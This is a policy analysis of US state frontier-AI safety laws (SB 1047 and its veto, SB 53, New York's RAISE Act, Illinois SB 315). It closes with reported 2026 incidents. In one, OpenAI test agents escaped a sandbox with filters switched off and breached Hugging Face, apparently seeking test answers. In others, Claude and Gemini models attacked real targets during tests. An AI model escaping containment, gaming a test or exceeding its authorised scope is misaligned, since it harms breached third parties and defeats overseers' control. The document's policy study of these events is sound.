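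Legislators weakened the standard of proof in stages. The 16 April amendment to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) changed the determination to a "limited duty exemption". A later amendment, which LegiPlex reproduces, replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". The Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption in June. In August, "reasonable care" replaced the remaining references to assurance.

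| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, or give reasonable assurance | take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Supervision | new Frontier Model Division | Attorney General, plus a nine-member board to approve regulations |
| False certification | perjury | no perjury clause |
| Fines | for any violation | only after harm or for an imminent threat |
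| Injunctions | only after harm or for an imminent threat | no such condition |
| Outside audits | "as appropriate" | every year from 2026 |

Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" shifted the legal test from the outcome to the developer's conduct. Suppose three outside teams try and fail to get a new model to help with an attack on the power grid, but a hacker succeeds a month after release by a method nobody had thought of. Under the assurance standard, a court could ask whether the developer's protocol had given reasonable assurance that this would not happen. Under the care standard, the developer could defend itself by showing that its tests were as rigorous as those of its competitors, which the final bill listed as a relevant factor. When nobody knows the probability of a harm, a company can more easily prove that it was careful than that the harm was unlikely.

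The bill's standard of reasonable care was also familiar, since California's civil code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 would have applied a similar standard before anyone was hurt and specified the precautions developers must take. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and publish it with permitted redactions, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and install safeguards. The bill would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

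The shutdown duty alarmed developers of open models because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The Assembly committee's staff replied that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. This limit protected open release, but it also meant there would be no power to shut down a dangerous model's copies outside the developer's control, where that power might matter most.

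### The new agency and enforcement before harm

The February draft would have had the Frontier Model Division issue safety guidance, accredit auditors, publish anonymised incident reports and charge fees, among other tasks. By August the legislature had removed the division from the bill. An existing agency would write the regulations, and a board of outside experts would approve them. Companies would send their incident reports and compliance statements to the Attorney General. A senior officer would still have to sign each compliance statement, but no longer under penalty of perjury.

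The two drafts put opposite conditions on the Attorney General's powers. Under the February draft, a company that skipped its tests could have faced a fine even if nothing went wrong, but a court could have issued an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The August draft limited fines to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, but it did not put that condition on injunctions. The state could therefore have gone to court before a disaster to make a company run its tests, but it could not have fined the company for skipping them.

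For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Even the larger fine would have been only 6% of the smallest property loss that the bill counted as critical harm. Most of the deterrence would have come from damages, including punitive damages, which the Attorney General could also have sought. Victims would have kept their ordinary right to sue.

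Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped the new agency and the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, and let companies design their own safety plans and answer for the results. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to prescribe methods. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. The amendments therefore reflected the views of people who took the harms seriously but doubted that anyone knew how to prevent them at least as much as the views of people who thought the harms imaginary.

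### What the legislature had before it

The committees received plenty of expert opinion but few measurements. The Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes the 2023 open letters on pausing AI development and on extinction, a think-tank report in favour of acting early, and the voluntary promises seven companies made to the White House. It also notes that in 2018 the legislature endorsed principles describing AI's risks as potentially "catastrophic or existential". The Assembly committee's analysis opens with a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

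Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both sent statements supporting the bill. Hinton said it was "critical that we have legislation with real teeth". Bengio called the bill a practical way to have systems above a certain level of capability tested. Their expertise in how models learn gives them standing to say that progress has been faster than expected. In their statements, neither man described how a model would produce mass casualties or estimated the odds.

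The most useful evidence came from METR, in a passage that the Center for AI Safety quoted. After testing early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, METR thought it was "no longer obvious" that more capable systems would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. It said that somebody needed to check whether such systems would be dangerous, but did not claim that they would be.

Assembly staff described SB 1047's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and acknowledged that models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might be completely harmless.

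The legislature had less information about cost. The Judiciary Committee's analysis does not estimate what compliance would cost a developer. Under "fiscal effect", the Assembly committee's analysis states only that the bill is "keyed fiscal", which means a committee on state spending must also examine it. Such committees mainly consider what a bill will cost the government.

### Were the harms hypothetical?

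The trade group Chamber of Progress argued that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The Judiciary Committee's staff replied that leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies had publicly warned of such harms. Those warnings showed that informed people were worried but did not prove that they were right.

The harms were hypothetical in that no covered model was known to exist and no model had caused a critical harm. But Chamber of Progress made a much stronger claim, that the harms had "no basis in reality", and had no evidence for this, such as a reason why larger models would never find exploitable flaws in infrastructure.

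Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the senior member of her party on the House science committee, told Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated ones, such as discrimination, disinformation and fake sexual images. She also thought the science of testing was too immature to base legal duties on. On her first point, however, the bill covered harms far short of human extinction, such as a $500 million cyberattack. A legislature can also deal with more than one kind of harm, and in the month before the veto Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks". Her second point was harder to answer, because the bill required companies to run tests that nobody had yet validated.

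Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle national security risks. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that it was "vital" for companies to follow safety requirements, including outside testing before release. The two positions are compatible if the requirements are federal, but Congress had not passed any such requirements.

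Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, objected to regulating models at all. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that safety depends on the application. France, Germany and Italy had used the same argument against the EU's rules, and it has the same weakness when the attacker uses the developer's own chatbot. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford among the bill's leading critics. She said she was not against AI governance, but she objected to the bill's liability and shutdown duties for developers. She expected that developers who feared liability for other people's misuse would stop releasing open models, which would most hurt university researchers, who cannot afford to train their own.

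### Whether a duty costs little if the harm never comes

Wiener and his allies replied that if large models are harmless, their developers will run some tests, find nothing and release the product. This argument did not depend on proving the danger. The Assembly committee's staff called such assessments the "bare minimum". In ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener describes the bill as writing into law promises that large companies had already made. OpenAI said it had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, so companies were already doing some of the work the bill would have required.

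If five developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance (an invented figure), the total would be $25 million a year. If the harms are impossible, the state would be making developers waste that money, though it is a small amount compared with the cost of the models. If the harms are possible, the bill would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $500 million attack by five percentage points, or that of a $10 billion grid attack by a quarter of a point. On direct costs alone, the reply is persuasive for the largest disasters and doubtful for those just above the bill's threshold.

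It is less persuasive about the bill's indirect effects. Li objected that some research would never happen because cautious companies would keep their models closed. That loss would not appear in any compliance budget. The bill required reasonable care over modified copies as well as the original, so the risk she described was real, though the threshold limited it to a few very expensive models.

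The amendments raised some of the bill's costs and lowered others. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that removing the limited duty exemption made the bill more expensive without making anyone safer. The exemption would have let a developer with a demonstrably harmless model avoid most of the burden. Without it, that developer would have needed the same protocol and annual audits as everyone else. The limit on fines lowered costs, since a company whose model harmed and threatened nobody would never have paid one.

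The argument from existing promises also has a drawback for its supporters. If companies already do what the bill requires, a statute adds little burden but also does little to improve safety. It is useful when a company would otherwise abandon a promise, perhaps because a rival was about to release a competing model.

### The veto message

According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted most of Wiener's premises. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might well have to act alone. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

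Newsom's main objection was that the bill used a model's size to measure its danger. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not it was deployed in a high-risk setting.

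Wiener replied, in a statement that the California Senate published, that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. But the two complaints are consistent, because if size is a poor guide to danger, a threshold based on it will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made this argument to the Judiciary Committee in April.

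Newsom suggested replacing model size with other criteria, namely where a system is deployed, whether it uses sensitive data and whether it makes critical decisions. Those criteria suit software that approves loans or runs a water plant. But someone seeking help with a pathogen may use an ordinary chatbot, which no list of high-risk settings would include. Newsom's point that small models can also be dangerous is a better argument for adding a second test for them, such as the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, than for having no law for large ones.

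Newsom also objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how capabilities have grown and where they are heading. Wiener had offered a rough version in April, arguing from the relation between compute and performance, but he had cited no data on the dangerous tasks themselves. In his reply to the veto, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence. He was right that experts had helped to write it, but the committees' records support Newsom's narrower point about trajectory analysis, since the case for 10²⁶ rested on a general trend and expert judgement.

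Newsom did not explain what finding would have satisfied him. He praised federal guidance aimed at "demonstrable risks" but also refused to wait for a catastrophe, the only conclusive demonstration. That leaves evidence from tests and near misses. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep replicable test records and report incidents, and the Attorney General could have obtained their unredacted protocols and audits. Newsom therefore rejected the bill for lack of the kind of evidence it would have helped produce.

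In his reasons for the veto, Newsom did not object to the disputed provisions on liability, the standard of reasonable care, the audits or the $500 million figure, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found it hard to see why a governor who wanted mandatory safety protocols would reject a bill whose main effect was to require them. That description leaves out the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but Newsom did not object to the ban either.

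Overriding the veto required two thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the bill by more than that, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the required 54, and neither house tried. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom asked Li and other researchers for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. That request led to the expert report behind California's next law.

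## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked three experts to study frontier models and advise the state on governing them. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised the bill; Jennifer Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. Within 13 months of the final report, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws that rely mainly on disclosure.

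### The California report

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill and did not forecast when models would become dangerous. Such a forecast is one thing Newsom might have meant by the "trajectory analysis" he found missing from SB 1047. They reported that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, but experts disagreed on whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each view. They called the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unclear but growing. Some experts thought such harms were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within months.

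Bommasani and colleagues argued that this disagreement did not justify waiting until people were harmed. They counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm, and argued that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. But nuclear physics was a more mature science. They conceded that AI has no rigorous science of evaluation, so predictions about future models are much less reliable.

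They supported the argument with three precedents. In the 1950s, studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they publicly emphasised doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. A 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute warned that burning fossil fuels could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company described such projections as uncertain.

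The internet example concerns security flaws that researchers had discussed since the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the machines on the network. He lost control of it, and it compromised 5–10% of the machines within a day. The government prosecuted him but did not fix the underlying flaws, which were much harder to remove once the internet became commercial.

The energy case is the most relevant to speculative harm, because most of the damage was still in the future and the evidence came from models. Tobacco was already killing people when the companies concealed their research, so that case supports disclosure more than it supports acting before anyone is hurt. Bommasani and colleagues said that AI companies need not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. The warnings in all three cases proved right, a weakness they did not address. The report also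 describes successful regulation of pesticides, buildings and cars, but it includes no technology whose predicted disaster never came. Such cases would help show how often early warnings are wrong.

The precedents led Bommasani and colleagues to recommend transparency. Companies know the most about their own models, but major developers scored an average of 31% in a 2024 index for disclosing how they reduced risks. Published assessments, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reports would give legislators evidence they lacked, whether alarming or reassuring. In their report, Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify" and warned that transparency is often insufficient unless somebody can check what companies disclose.

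The final version could draw on evidence that emerged after the March draft. In April, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft. The final report also summarises feedback on the draft.

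Much of this new evidence came from documents that the companies published voluntarily and could stop publishing. This strengthened the case for mandatory disclosure, but it also meant legislators were relying on tests designed by the companies they might regulate.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced Senate Bill 53 in January 2025. In July he amended it to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the bill as an attempt to codify the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

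AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The text opens with findings that borrow heavily from the report. In them, the legislature expresses "concern" that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" and names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

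- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires both a specified amount of harm and a specified cause, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if either were enough.

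### How likely and how large

The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it does not include the foreseeability test that appeared in Wiener's first draft of SB 1047. A court would probably take "material" to exclude trivial risks. It would still have to decide whether a risk is trivial if an optimist puts the yearly chance of an attack on the power grid at 1 in 1,000 and the attack would cause $10 billion in damage.

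To "materially contribute" to harm is probably a lower bar than SB 1047's test, which was to cause or "materially enable" it. On this reading, a model could contribute to an attack that would have succeeded without it, but more slowly. The definition also covers the developer's storage of a model, so a company has to consider what a thief might do with the weights.

The Legislature's findings do not explain why it chose 50 people and $1 billion. Judged by deaths alone, an event that killed 51 people would be only "moderate" on the scale that the House of Lords committee used. California's threshold for people is therefore fairly low, and its financial threshold is double the one in SB 1047.

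Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value doesn't count as damage. The text leaves open whether lost business counts. Suppose an AI agent shuts down the grid for two days, damages little equipment and costs factories $3 billion in output. The state would call that a disaster, but a developer could argue that almost no property was damaged or lost.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. If a model steals $20 million from each of 60 companies, the total is $1.2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 60.

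### A cyberattack without a human in charge

SB 53's clause on weapons applies when a model helps a person, but its clause on cyberattacks applies only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directs a model through each step of an attack on the grid is supervising it, so the cyberattack clause does not apply even if the model finds every flaw and writes all the code. SB 1047 had covered precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

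| Event, each with 60 deaths | Does a listed cause apply? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent attacks the grid on its own initiative | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model's attack on the grid | Probably not |
| A model gives a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent | Yes |
| A model built into the grid's controls fails by accident | Only if it evaded control |

Intermediate cases will be hard to classify. In the intrusion that Bengio and colleagues described, models automated 80–90% of the effort and people did the rest. Under SB 53, the classification would depend on whether the human share was "meaningful", a word the statute does not define. The human share might not be meaningful if the attackers had only chosen a target and then left the models unsupervised, but it probably would be if they had approved each stage.

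The legislature did not explain why it treated the two kinds of help differently. One possible reason is that criminals already carry out many cyberattacks with ordinary software, so a clause on assisted hacking could have covered nearly every useful programming model. The $1 billion threshold would have excluded most of those attacks, though. The narrower clause also leaves out large attacks in which people use a model as a tool, even though these were among the dangers with the most evidence at the time.

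SB 53 also has three exclusions: lawful activity by the federal government; harm caused by a model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially; and information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Because of the quoted words, a company cannot excuse its chatbot's advice on nerve agents by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. This third exclusion resembles the report's test of "marginal risk", meaning the risk that models add to the dangers already posed by search engines and other technologies.

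### Who must disclose what

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would be exempt from most duties, regardless of what its model could do.

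Large developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, use outside assessors, secure model weights and decide whether to release a model. The statute lets each company decide what its framework says on each topic. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

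Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller company's report need contain little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include these summaries in the system card that most leading companies already publish.

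Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies. This duty can cover unreleased models. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that biosecurity rules apply to laboratory research whether or not anyone releases a product, and that AI models might evade oversight inside the company. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the public has to rely on state officials to notice a problem. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state.

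SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. This matters because the statute lets companies take many risks as long as they disclose them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees lack this protection but can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

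The Attorney General may seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the act's penalty clause does not apply to them.

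### Why disclosure replaced reasonable care

A court enforcing SB 1047's duty of reasonable care might have had to judge whether a company's precautions against an unprecedented event were adequate, using the immature tests that Zoe Lofgren had objected to. Under SB 53, a court instead compares the company's conduct with what it published.

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that completes more than 4 of its 20 exercises in breaking into grid software, then releases one that completes 7. The Attorney General needs to prove only the promise, the score and the release, without estimating the chance of a real attack. But if the developer had set its limit at 8, the same release would have been lawful.

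The legislature acknowledged this limit of disclosure when it wrote in the findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". That sentence explains the law's purpose but imposes no duty of care. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 had been its reliance on model size, yet he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. A poor measure does less harm in a disclosure law. Under SB 53, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, whereas SB 1047 would have required annual audits and the ability to shut the model down. But SB 53 still doesn't cover dangerous models below the threshold, and the legislature said in its findings that such models might need further legislation.

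From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, but only the legislature can change them. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a company whose largest model used 10²⁵ FLOP will pass 10²⁶ in about 20 months. The threshold will cover many more companies unless the legislature raises it, although the revenue test would exempt the smaller ones from most of the requirements.

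### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, before SB 53 became law. When it passed the Senate on 12 June 2025, its sponsor, state senator Andrew Gounardes (2025), compared its safeguards to seat belts and airbags. The comparison explains the aim well but overstates the evidence for the safeguards. According to figures in the California report, seat belts have saved over 8,900 American lives a year. But nobody has measured how much a safety plan for an AI model reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

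The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept much of SB 1047. Developers would have needed "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not have released a model that created such a risk. They would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. To address one weakness of compute thresholds, the bill covered models distilled from larger ones if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

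The June bill was narrower than SB 53 in one respect. If a person used a model to do harm, the developer would have been responsible only if that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Even at a pessimistic estimate of 5% a year, a grid attack would hardly be probable. The ban on release might therefore have had little effect on deliberate misuse, the danger its supporters often stressed.

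A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill in exchange for signing it, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026) on 8 January, repealed the act's entire article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law.

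| | June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | more than 50 |
| Financial threshold | at least $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
| Models | over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Main duties apply to | developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | developers with revenue over $500 million |
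| Release | prohibited if it creates an unreasonable risk | allowed, subject to the developer's own framework |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new maximum fines, as listed by BillTrack50, are a tenth of the old ones. The senators copied California's text so closely that they kept its mention of AI's potential to advance "wildfire forecasting and prevention". They also copied the definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that a cyberattack happen without meaningful human oversight. They left out California's finding about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and wrote only that advanced systems might pose catastrophic risks.

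MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that some of the original act survived. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as in the June bill, while California allows 15 days in most cases. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each topic, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. These requirements give officials slightly more power to reject a vague document. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

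Hochul's objection applies to parts of the June text. A company could reasonably ask what level of risk is "unreasonable" when nobody knows the probability of the harm. The legislature could have specified the tests or the acceptable level of risk, but it removed the duty instead.

### Illinois and the auditors

Illinois was the first state to require an outside check. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Capitol News Illinois quotes him as saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

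The Illinois law follows SB 53 in its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois whistleblower rules as stronger than California's, citing anonymous reporting, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, but SB 53 also contains all three. Illinois does go further by requiring every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

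The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which a House member introduced in February 2025, proposed annual audits before SB 315 did. In California, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require annual audits from 2030, which would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted version of SB 53 has no audit requirement. Illinois has given the industry two years less to prepare than the California amendment would have.

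The Senate's version of the Illinois text, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how an audit works. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

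The auditor checks compliance. In the example of the 20 exercises, it can check whether the developer ran them, recorded the score correctly and kept to its limit. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether a model that completes 4 of them is safe to release. An auditor would struggle to judge that, because there is no record of real attacks to compare the test scores with.

The law also does not specify who is competent to do this work. California returned to that problem in 2026 with two measures on verification. In its first draft, from 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers' precautions, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, also first drafted in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Some public supervision of auditors seems necessary, because an auditor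 that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to please them, even if no single fee depends on the result.

### Too broad, too narrow or only on paper

Industry groups thought even SB 53 went too far. A September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have responded to the latest changes to the bill.

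The best argument that the laws are too broad is that almost any disaster could count as a "foreseeable and material risk", so a cautious company might assess dozens of remote scenarios. But the listed causes and the thresholds limit the number considerably, and the company decides how much effort each scenario deserves. The law also applies fully only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already publish similar documents. Their extra cost is probably small, though the legislature did not estimate it in its findings.

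Companies also worry about having to satisfy several states at once. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees the same three statutes as a de facto national standard. The second description fits the texts better, since one framework could satisfy all three states on most points. Companies of this size can manage the differences in deadlines, agencies and audits, but the burden would grow if a dozen more states each added a requirement.

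It is easier to show that the laws are too narrow. They omit attacks that people direct, accidents in which a model fails without evading control, and harm spread over many incidents. They also omit ordinary-scale fraud, sexual images of children and discrimination, harms for which the California report found established evidence. Supporters can reply that other laws deal with many of these harms, and that a statute covering every harm would have been harder to pass and enforce. That is a fair answer on discrimination, but it does not explain why the definition should exclude an attack on the grid because a criminal was supervising the model.

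The most serious objection is that companies can comply without becoming safer. They write their own limits, so a developer is much more likely to be fined if its promises are strict than if they are vague. The laws could therefore encourage companies to weaken their frameworks. The tobacco case gives some reason to worry, since the one-line warning required on cigarette packets in 1966 was also a disclosure rule, and the industry had lobbied for it to avoid something stronger.

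Supporters can answer that a published framework is still more useful than a private intention, because rivals, journalists and employees can read it, and a company that removes a limit must justify the change publicly. The false-statement rule also discourages developers from claiming precautions they do not take, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. These pressures work best on companies that care about their reputations.

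The Illinois audits strengthen the reply because an outsider will have to check whether each company did what it promised. They may also help the other states. If an auditor finds that a developer ignored its framework, the published report could give California's Attorney General grounds to investigate the same conduct under SB 53.

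## The cyber incidents of 2026 measured against the laws

Less than a week after Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Two earlier events had also raised questions about the new laws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used its models to attack other organisations. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was so good at finding software flaws.

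### Three events and some related ones

People directed the espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and breached a few of them. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in only at a handful of decision points. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) calls the campaign the largest cyberattack conducted with AI agents.

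Mythos Preview caused no known harm when Anthropic announced it. The company gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give defenders time to prepare. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) mentions claims that even people without security training had used the model to find flaws and build working attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish in some attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

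The Hugging Face breach began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of the filters that normally block such activity. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, the models escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and gained access to a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and some of its service credentials. OpenAI's early explanation was that the models were trying to do well in the test and had inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions. METR, which investigated the breach, found that about 700 agents had taken part.

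Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after this disclosure, and five days later it publicly identified the agents as its own.

Anthropic found the three break-ins by its models when it reviewed more than 141,000 of its tests. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports that three versions of Claude were involved, and that Anthropic said Claude had neither escaped its test environment nor deliberately tried to. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a security test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Gemini had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the test.

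These distinctions affect how the laws apply. OpenAI's agents left an environment meant to contain them, which fits most definitions of loss of control. According to the companies, the Claude and Gemini models were carrying out their assigned exercise, but against real targets.

### Which laws were in force

The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied during all three events, but Lawfare explains that the AI Office could only engage with companies informally until August 2026. If the spies in the September 2025 espionage campaign used a model that was already on the EU market when the duties began, Anthropic still had almost two years to bring it into compliance.

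California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it was in force during the Mythos release and the Hugging Face breach but not during the espionage campaign. New York was not yet enforcing its act, Illinois had just passed its own, and Britain had no such law.

### What a company has to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines for each kind of result and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention. SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident".

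| Event | AI Act | Code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Yes | 10 days | 15 days, if caused by loss of control, stolen or altered model weights, or a catastrophic risk |
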